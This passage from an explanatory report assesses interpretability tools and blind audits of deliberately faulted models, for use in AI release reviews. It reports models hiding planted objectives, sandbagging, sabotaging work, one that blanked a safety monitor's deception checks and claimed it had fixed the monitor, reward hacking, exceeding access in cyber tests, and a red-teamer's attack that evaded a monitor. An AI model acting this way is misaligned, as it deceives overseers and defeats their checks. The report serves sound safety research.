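where **w** is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe reads several tokens, researchers often average the scores.

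A probe's high score on new examples is evidence that the activations contain information that separates lies from honest answers, at least in data like the test data. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the probe has found dishonesty rather than something that accompanies it. If the false reports in the training set were all longer than the accurate ones, the probe might be measuring length. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that some deception probes often flag fiction and role-play, so they may partly be detecting creative writing. A probe might also have memorised which words go with which label. Researchers can check for this by giving words random labels and testing whether a probe learns those equally well, a control described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026).

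### How well deception probes work

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a much-cited test of linear probes for strategic deception. They gave a model factual statements with instructions to be either honest or deceptive, and trained a probe to distinguish the resulting activations. In the main result, the probe flagged at least 96% of deceptive answers and 1% of ordinary ones.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found that the code didn't match the published method. The probe judged each whole answer by its average token score, but the code had set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers in the role-playing test. The probe itself had not changed, so to interpret a detection rate, a reviewer needs to know exactly how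 the developer chose the threshold.

Cooney and colleagues also tested probes on 31 newer open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used 64 prompts that led the models to lie and 64 that kept them honest. They tried their version of the 2025 probe and another that reads the activations as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. Both probes tended to work better on more capable models.

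The results were much worse on 13 models that the team had trained to hide something. One of these relied on a belief that its user was female when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The 2025 probe's median score fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, and the follow-up probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

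Part of the drop again came from the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, and guessing gives 0.5. The 2025 probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to rank lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated them. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful as one part of an audit, but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

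*Telling FIBS*, published four months later, reports more encouraging results. For the paper, researchers at FAR.AI trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, and their larger designs read many tokens across six layers. In one test, agents received secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a strong monitor that read only the agent's actions.

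The same researchers tested their probes on seven of the model types that Cooney's team had trained, plus one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, so better probes can detect much of what the earlier ones missed. But the researchers also tried a much simpler method, in which they asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

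The exceptions matter as much to a reviewer as the averages. One model had learned to promote a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers, but only 2% when it gave the same denial to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. A reviewer who questioned it only as a free user would have seen almost no sign of the goal from the probe.

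A probe with a high AUROC can also have a low detection rate when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive sessions, and at 1% only 18.9%. Even at 1%, long sessions would often trigger false alarms. If these were independent, about 39% of harmless 50-turn sessions would have at least one. The agent in this test was Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processing Gemini's transcripts. Outsiders can use this approach without access to Gemini's weights, but it shows how GLM represents the transcript, not what Gemini believed.

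### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its makers chose to label. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a very large collection of activations without labels, in the hope that recognisable concepts will emerge. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the activations **h** into a long list of feature strengths, **f** = ReLU(**W**ₑ**h** + **b**ₑ). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
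2. A decoder adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, to rebuild the activations: **ĥ** = **W**_d **f** + **b**_d.
3. Training reduces the loss ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|.
4. People, or another language model, look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label.

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises having many active features. Raising λ gives shorter, more readable lists of features but usually a worse reconstruction. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reported in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the second penalty also introduces biases, and they proposed a design that reduced them. Within about a year, several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind were asking whether sparse autoencoders were useful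 enough to keep improving.

An autoencoder might list features labelled "failed test", "reassurance" and "false statement" for the coding agent's false report. This would be evidence that recognisable patterns were active when the agent wrote the report. It wouldn't show that the labels were right in this context, that the agent relied on any of these features, or that the list was complete.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared autoencoders with linear probes on the practical task of detecting harmful user requests to the model Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful. The team had expected autoencoders to do better on this data, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental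 patterns.

The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A classifier using the best single autoencoder feature did worse, even after the team retrained the autoencoders on chat data. Classifiers using five or more features almost matched the probe on familiar data but generalized less well to unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team predicted.

Autoencoders did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its training data. A feature for question marks showed that only the harmless examples contained questions, and the team corrected this before making the comparison. The correction also helped the linear probe. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could uncover similar flaws in datasets. After its own results and others like them, the DeepMind team gave lower priority to research on improving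 autoencoders.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to part of this reasoning. He argued that the experiment did not test whether autoencoders find a complete set of concepts, because even an autoencoder that broke activations into concepts perfectly might not make a better classifier. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability when researchers use it only to classify. His objection weakens the general conclusion about autoencoders, but a reviewer who can name and label the danger should still start with a probe. An autoencoder is more useful for suggesting dangers that nobody had thought to label.

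Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did test completeness in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may behave differently, but the result casts doubt on Grosse's premise that the dictionary would contain the features that matter.

### Steering and ablation

Steering moves a claim from association to intervention. Researchers first need a direction **Δ** in the activations. They can take it from a probe or an autoencoder feature, or they can average the activations over two sets of prompts that differ only in the property of interest and subtract one average from the other. They then add it to the activations while the model runs:

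**h**′ = **h** + α‖**h**‖ **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖

Here α sets the strength of the push relative to the size of the activations. Researchers generate many answers with and without the push. They should also try pushes of the same size in random directions, since any large disturbance might change what a model writes.

Ablation removes a pattern from a model's activations. If **u** is the pattern's direction, scaled to length 1, then **h**′ = **h** − (**u** · **h**)**u** removes the part of the activations **h** that lies along **u**. If the model gets worse at a task after researchers remove a direction that a probe found, this is evidence that the model was using that direction.

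*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an example that resembles a safety question. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then pushed its activations from "reward" towards "penalty" at a single token, which increased odd answers more than pushing in a random direction did. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its answer. But the result was fragile, because small details of the prompt could change the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

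A successful intervention shows that changing a pattern *can* change the behaviour. Suppose strengthening an "honesty" feature makes the coding agent report the failed tests. The original false report might still have had another cause, such as a misread log, which the stronger feature happened to counteract. Ablating the agent's representation of the failures would be a more direct test, but if the behaviour didn't change, the result would be ambiguous. The agent might not have used that information, or it might also have represented it elsewhere. Steering can also be unreliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the same model from a "rabbit" rhyme to a "mouse" rhyme, they succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

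Developers also use steering in release assessments to reduce a model's awareness of being tested. Here too, a reviewer needs to know whether the steering changed anything else.

### Tracing circuits

Steering tests one pattern at a time. Circuit tracing tries to map the whole route from a prompt to an answer, as a network of features called an attribution graph. The usual steps are:

1. Train transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders. They use a small number of features to imitate the computation in the model's layers.
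2. Put the transcoders in place of those parts of the model, to make a "replacement model", and run the prompt through it.
3. Hold fixed where the model directs its attention, so that each feature has a simple additive effect on later ones.
4. Calculate the effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the answer.
5. Remove the weak connections and group related features, often by hand.

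*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of the connection from a source feature *s* to a target *t* as

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*ₛ is how active the source is and *w* is its influence on the target per unit of activity. A source with activity 4 and influence 0.5 contributes 2 to the target. Another with activity 3 and influence 0.4 contributes 1.2 and matters less.

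Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph on a case very similar to the coding agent's. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. The graph showed that the model had relied on an answer it computed while reading the question. A feature for "ends in 91" from that computation outcompeted one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. Another interpretability method showed signs that the model represented something as incorrect, but only when it answered. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

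The graph supports a detailed claim about how the model produced one answer to one prompt, but the model might reach its next answer by another route. Since the method holds attention fixed, it doesn't explain why the model attended to one number more than another. The graph also describes the replacement model, so it can be internally consistent and still mispredict the original model's behavior. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image generator, checks for this by removing one feature at a time from the original model and comparing the changes with those the graph predicts. A reviewer should ask for the same check on a language model before accepting a graph as an account of how the model produced its answer.

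### Activation oracles

Lists of features and diagrams take time to interpret. Activation verbalizers are language models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about those activations. It is usually a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. Researchers insert the activations where the oracle would normally receive words and add a question such as "Did the model know that the tests had failed?"

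Even a simple question to an oracle needs a careful procedure. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers take an activation from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the model's layers. They ask the oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and compare the probabilities of the two answers. Because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last, they repeat the question with the options reversed and average the results.

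An oracle can give a confident answer that has no basis in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording moved their oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. When they asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, the oracle produced an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. An ordinary oracle's answer also comes without a measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate that confidence, using models that held a secret word. Having the oracle score every candidate answer gave the highest accuracy on all four oracles tested, but this requires an auditor to list the possible answers in advance, and in a real audit the list may not include the dangerous one.

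A negative answer from an activation oracle does not show that a concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots for particular concepts, which an oracle may fail to name even though the activations contain them. A positive answer may also come from the nearby text, which an oracle can sometimes reconstruct from the activations and then reason about like any other reader. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, say that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Their improved training made oracles much more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

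### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder writes a description without receiving a question, so it has no hint of what the researcher hopes to find. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer (AV) turns an activation **h** into a text *z*, and the reconstructor (AR) tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. After an initial stage on summaries written by Claude, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together to reduce the average value of

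‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²

The idea is that if the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain much of the activation's information. In the models tested, the descriptions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

A text description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev's experiment with a similar tool, in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

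The descriptions contain many unsupported claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined four of these tools that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each description into claims, checked these against the text the model had been processing, and found that between 76% and 93% were unsupported or contradicted. When they used a similar tool that they had trained themselves on a passage about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description gave him three different invented names.

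The same descriptions still carried useful information. A second language model, given only the description, picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. An unsupported claim may also be true of the model. For example, "the model suspects a test" might be true even if the text never mentions tests, but a reviewer has no direct way to check it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They established these rules for claims about the text, and it is uncertain how well the rules apply to claims about what the model thinks.

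Further training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat during training, and Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims by adding a short final stage in which another model rewarded verifiably true statements. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that some skills useful for audits declined after the first 100 training steps, even though reconstruction kept improving. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a tool is ready for an audit.

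The claim about these tools most relevant to release decisions is that they can detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any token mentioned a test. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test in its output. Measured awareness rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

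*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these checks do not show that the model believes it is being tested. The measure would have moved in the same way if the activations represented only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as a way to compare evaluations, and don't claim that a result of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. A reviewer can reasonably use it to decide which tests to distrust, but should be more careful about using it to argue that a model behaved well because it recognised a test.

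### Whether the tools help predict behaviour

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model will do when circumstances change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using unexpected behaviour they found in realistic conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed two of the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

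The researchers then gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also question an activation oracle, read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder, or inspect sparse autoencoder features. None of these tools improved the agent's predictions over the transcript alone, for either of the two models studied. The result held when the researchers used agents from other companies and when another AI tried overnight to improve the instructions.

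The outputs usually mentioned both the detail that mattered and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal relationship in only 0.6% of cases. The study is evidence against *reading* activations to establish causes, but it did not test intervention, because the researchers barred the agents from steering or intervening in any other way. The same kinds of tools have done better in audits of models with planted faults, where the goal is to find a secret that the transcript does not reveal.

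What a method can show may also depend on how capable the studied model is. Bazzani and Mossing asked the small model Qwen3-8B to infer facts about a text, such as its writer's native language. With almost every phrasing of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the text alone. So the descriptions can bring out information that a weak model holds but fails to report, though a stronger model reading the same text may need them less.

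### Matching the method to the decision

Some of these methods only need to read activations, while others must change them or train new models. The compute they need also varies widely. The main stage of training a natural language autoencoder for a 27-billion-parameter model took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Running the autoencoder on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. It may not need retraining for every new version of the model, at least when the changes are small. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) found that such tools still worked on lightly retrained copies of a model, with noticeably poorer reconstruction only for the largest one tested.

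| Method | Question it answers | Time and access needed | Blocking a release | Clearing a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Do the activations contain information that separates known examples of a property? | Fast and cheap once labelled examples exist; read access to activations | Good for raising an alarm, which someone should then confirm by other means | Weak: covers only the labelled property, and may miss lies that arose in another way |
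| Sparse autoencoder | Which recognisable patterns are active here? | Costly to train, cheaper to run afterwards; read access to many activations | Good for suggesting what to investigate | Very weak: the dictionary may lack the dangerous concept |
| Steering or ablation | Does changing this pattern change the behaviour? | Many repeated runs for each hypothesis; ability to change activations | Strong when the effect is specific and repeatable, and random directions do not produce it | Weak: no effect may mean that the model represents the same thing elsewhere |
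| Circuit tracing | By what route did the model produce this answer? | Trained transcoders, then expert work on each prompt; full access to the model | Strong for a single dangerous output, if interventions on the original model agree | Very weak: explains one answer at a time |
| Activation oracle | What do the activations indicate about a question the reviewer has chosen? | A retrained copy of the model, then quick queries; weights and activations | Useful as a lead, but not sufficient alone | Very weak: may miss concepts that are present, and may invent an answer |
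| Natural language autoencoder | What might the activations represent, when nobody has chosen a question? | Expensive to train and slow on long transcripts; weights and activations | Useful for finding unexpected leads, which need independent confirmation | Very weak: most specific claims may be unsupported, and silence does not show absence |

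## Testing the method on models with known faults

When an interpretability method finds no sign of a dangerous goal in a new model, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the method has detected faults deliberately planted in other models, known as model organisms. A negative result is meaningful evidence if the method has found nine out of ten planted faults, but very weak evidence if nobody has tested it this way.

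In the most careful trials of this kind, called blind audits, the investigators do not know whether the model has a fault or what it might be.

### How a blind audit works

One group of researchers prepares the models and another audits them:

1. The first group chooses a fault and plants it, for example by training a model on transcripts of bad behaviour or on invented documents that describe the model behaving badly.
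2. It checks on fresh tasks that the model really has the fault. Otherwise an auditor who found nothing might be right.
3. It trains the model not to admit the fault. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models for such trials, makes this a requirement, because "freely confessing models poorly approximate concealed misalignment" and are trivial to detect.
4. It adds some models without the fault. If every model were faulty, an auditor could get a perfect score by condemning them all.
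5. The auditors receive a fixed amount of time and a particular set of tools. Some may only be able to talk to the model, while others also get its weights or its training data.
6. The auditors commit to an answer, preferably as a probability, before anyone tells them the truth.

The detection rate depends heavily on what counts as finding the fault. An auditor may report that a model sometimes gives strange advice without knowing what goal causes it. A study that counts this as a success will report a higher rate than one that requires the auditor to identify the goal.

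### The hidden objective and the four teams

Most later audits follow the pattern of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They wanted to give a model a hidden goal rather than just a bad habit, and chose one involving reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases. The model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

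Training the model to hide its goal was harder than the researchers expected. It readily confessed the goal until they gave it intensive further training to stop this, according to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6.

Four teams then had three days to investigate. The three with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

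The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts meant to make the model reveal its fault. With the autoencoder, an investigator could start from an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and see which features were active at that point. One of them was also active on text about the biases of reward models, which connected the habit to its cause. Other methods needed no interpretability. For example, the researchers had trained the model to hide its fault when it spoke as the assistant, but it revealed much more when they had it write the user's side of the conversation.

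The study showed that an audit can uncover a goal that a model has learned to hide. It's weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the teams that could read activations could also search the training data, which contained documents about the biases the model was exploiting. If a goal emerged by accident, there might be no such documents. All four teams also audited the same model, so the result is little evidence of how many different faults a team would catch. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model, which lets outsiders try their own methods on it.

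### When white-box tools help

*AuditBench* has many more targets, with 14 kinds of planted behaviour across 56 models. The behaviours include opposing AI regulation and deferring too much to the user. An AI agent audits the models with different sets of tools, and the researchers compare how often it succeeds with each set.

White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used only the models' outputs. The most effective of these had another model write many varied prompts for the model under audit. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but did not improve the agent's results when it had to choose when to use them and interpret their output. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave an agent tools like these to predict behaviour. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the agent, and a skilled human might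 get better results with the same tools.

The agent also had more success auditing models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents than models that had learned it from examples. Marks and colleagues had relied partly on documents, so their model may have been relatively easy to audit despite its training to hide its goal.

White-box access seems more valuable when a fault leaves nothing unusual in the transcript. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest over sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Some of the models imitated a weaker model, and a convincing imitation looks just like honest failure. *AuditBench* cites the contest as a case where access to outputs alone was not enough. Probes and other white-box methods looked more promising but were also unreliable, because the team that built the models could give them behaviours that fooled a simple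 probe.

These results do not show that either white-box or behavioural tools are better in general. When the right question reliably exposes a fault, the agent in *AuditBench* does better by asking more questions. But if a model is pretending to be weak, asking more questions may make the pretence more convincing.

### An audit of three saboteurs

The audits so far tested research methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested something closer to what Anthropic does before a release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign versions for comparison.

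To make a saboteur, the researchers told a model to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded what it did on real internal tasks. They then deleted the instruction and the model's private reasoning from the record and trained a new model on the rest, so that it learned to sabotage work without being asked. One of the three saboteurs was also trained on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing the company behave unethically.

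An automated agent then held about 2,100 conversations with the models, starting from roughly 700 instructions. In one conversation, the agent asked a model to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model rewrote the functions that checked for deception and self-preservation so that they returned nothing, and reported that it had fixed the monitor.

Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97 percent for each actual saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model.

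The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but its average scores and summary obscured them. All five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved in minor ways more often than Anthropic's released models, which hid the few serious cases. Bowman found the serious cases by reading the highest-scoring conversations. A reviewer who receives only the average scores from an audit should therefore ask for the highest-scoring transcripts.

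Treutlein and colleagues emphasise that this test was easy in an important respect, because the models had not been trained to conceal their sabotage. One model wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. The models also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. The audit relied on transcripts, so its success provides no evidence about interpretability.

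### The exercises in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic cites these audits as evidence that its alignment assessments work. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* concluded that the company's methods caught "at least the large majority of concerning behaviors studied". Two months later, its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview reported another exercise, in which the audit failed.

| Planted fault | Model | Who audited it | Result |
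|---|---|---|---|
| An objective the model had learned to hide | One version of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
| Ten quirks, each described in the model's instructions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Automated behavioural audit, no humans | 7 of 10 found |
| Subtle misalignment from realistic variants of Anthropic's own training | Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Automated behavioural audit, then a brief human review | 4 of 4 found |
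| Open sabotage of Anthropic | Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One person with an automated agent | 3 of 3 found |
| Bugs introduced only after several sessions that share a memory file | One model | Anthropic's alignment audit | Missed |

One of the three quirks the automated audit missed was directly relevant to sabotage. The model deliberately did weak research, which can look like a lack of skill.

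In the exercise that failed, Anthropic had trained a model to add bugs and flaws to code, but only after it had worked through several contexts that shared the same external memory file. The audit missed the behaviour because it never recreated that situation. The model had not been trained to hide the behaviour in other contexts. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the harmful behaviour, and its training monitors flagged the data used to plant it. The company also noted that its staff did not use models in a way that would trigger the fault at the time, but acknowledged that a new tool could change this.

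If we count the first exercise as a success, the audits found 15 of the 19 planted faults, or 79 percent. Even if these faults were a random sample of a larger set, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate would run from 54 to 94 percent. Pooling the results also treats the exercises as comparable, although they used different models, methods and standards of success.

The false alarm rate is even less certain. Bowman cleared both benign models, but with only two such models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 78 percent. When people briefly reviewed the four versions of Claude Sonnet 4, they also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four comparison models. Anthropic attributes this to how it trained those models.

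At least three of the five exercises tested behavioural audits, so the 79 percent is not a detection rate for interpretability. After interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks investigating Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It did not think they were likely to have caught a fault that was inactive in the contexts they studied.

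Anthropic acknowledged in February that it had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or on its most capable models, which are also the most likely to evade detection. When it retired its roadmap goal in October, it added that it had tested its alignment arguments on model organisms less extensively than it had intended. In its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

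### What a clear result is worth

A reviewer using these detection rates has to know how precise they are and then apply them to the model under review. The figures in this part are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

Suppose a method catches every planted fault in a trial. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

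*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a method finds the planted faults in all 10 test models, it could still miss up to about 26 percent of such faults, at 95 percent confidence. With no misses in 60 models, that upper bound falls to about 5 percent, and with no misses in 300, to about 1 percent.

The trials also have to be independent. *AuditBench* has 56 models but only 14 kinds of behaviour, an average of four models for each. If a method caught the fault in all 56 models, its miss rate would be no more than about 5 percent if the trials were independent. But if a method that catches a behaviour in one model nearly always catches it in the others with that behaviour, the effective sample is closer to 14 and the bound rises to about 19 percent. Adding new kinds of fault therefore helps more than adding more models with the same faults.

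Now suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a new model has a serious hidden fault. Call this probability *p*. The method detects such faults at a rate *d* and raises false alarms at a rate *f*. After a clear result, meaning no alarm, the probability of a fault is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of having a fault, and the method detects 70 percent of faults and raises false alarms on 10 percent of models without one. A clear result then lowers the probability of a fault to 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.855), or about 1.7 percent. But that detection rate was measured on planted faults. If the method catches only 20 percent of natural faults, a clear result lowers the probability only to about 4.5 percent.

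| Detection rate for natural faults | Probability of a fault after a clear result | Probability of a fault after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.7% | 27% |
| 45% | 3.1% | 19% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

A reviewer who gives equal weight to 70 and 20 percent should use the middle row. Even in the bottom row, an alarm nearly doubles the probability of a fault, so a method can be worth running even if the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence that the model has no fault.

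A larger trial would not remove the difference between the rows. Testing three hundred models with planted faults could measure the detection rate for those faults almost exactly and still leave the reviewer unsure which row applies.

### Whether planted faults are too easy to find

The main objection to all these exercises is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers can plant only faults they have thought of, and the people who design the audits tend to think of the same ones. Training a model on thousands of similar examples may also leave a stronger trace in its activations than a tendency that emerged gradually during ordinary training. If so, the artificial setting would help interpretability methods more than behavioural tests, and results from model organisms would overstate the value of interpretability methods.

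Results from Anthropic's monitoring show how much a detection rate can depend on who chose the faults. The company uses a monitor that reads both what its staff ask a model to do and what the model does. The monitor flagged 97 percent of one standard set of sabotage attempts, but roughly none of the attempts using the best strategy that a METR staff member devised during three weeks of attacking the system. Anthropic thinks its models would be unlikely to exploit the weaknesses without being told about them, which may be right, but neither figure can be treated as the monitor's general detection rate.

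One reply is that planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. Marks and colleagues worked hard to hide their model's objective, whereas a natural fault might be obvious to anyone who asked. Anthropic has tried to produce misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its normal training do not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. It argues that such misalignment should therefore be unlikely to arise by accident. The argument has some force, but it relies on experiments with models up to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic said that this significantly limited its confidence in applying it to Mythos Preview.

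Researchers can also plant faults more realistically. The four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 acquired their faults through variants of Anthropic's normal training, and nobody scripted the final behaviour. Mowshowitz describes a later experiment from Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. The model cheated less when they told it that a coding test was checking for cheating, and it often reasoned that the test required it not to cheat. The version from before this training showed no significant change. Such a model is much harder to audit than one that announces its goal, because it has learned to adapt to what the examiner is checking.

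The best evidence would come from faults that arise naturally, and Anthropic found some in 2026. During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems because a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that their targets were real. Its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", although they had found milder forms of the same behaviour.

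When Anthropic later recreated one such situation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts. A fault that frequent is easy to detect with the right test, but Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. As in the exercise with the memory file, the audit failed because nobody had created the conditions in which the model misbehaved. More sensitive instruments would not have helped much in either case unless they could detect a tendency while it was inactive.

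Developers could collect natural faults like this one and count how many their earlier audits had flagged. The result would be biased because it would leave out undiscovered faults, which are probably the hardest to find, but it would still be a useful check on the detection rate for planted faults. If a method caught 80 percent of planted faults and 30 percent of the natural ones that later came to light, a reviewer should rely on a rate of 30 percent or lower.

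For now, planted faults are more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. An audit that misses a fault its own developer planted has a real gap, as Anthropic learned from the memory-file model, but catching the fault is weaker evidence that the method works, because the test may have been too easy.

### Tests that fail in the same cases

A developer with an imperfect method can add a second one. If each method misses 30 percent of faults and the misses are independent, only 9 percent of faults will get past both. In the illustrative example, two clear results would lower the probability of a fault from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent.

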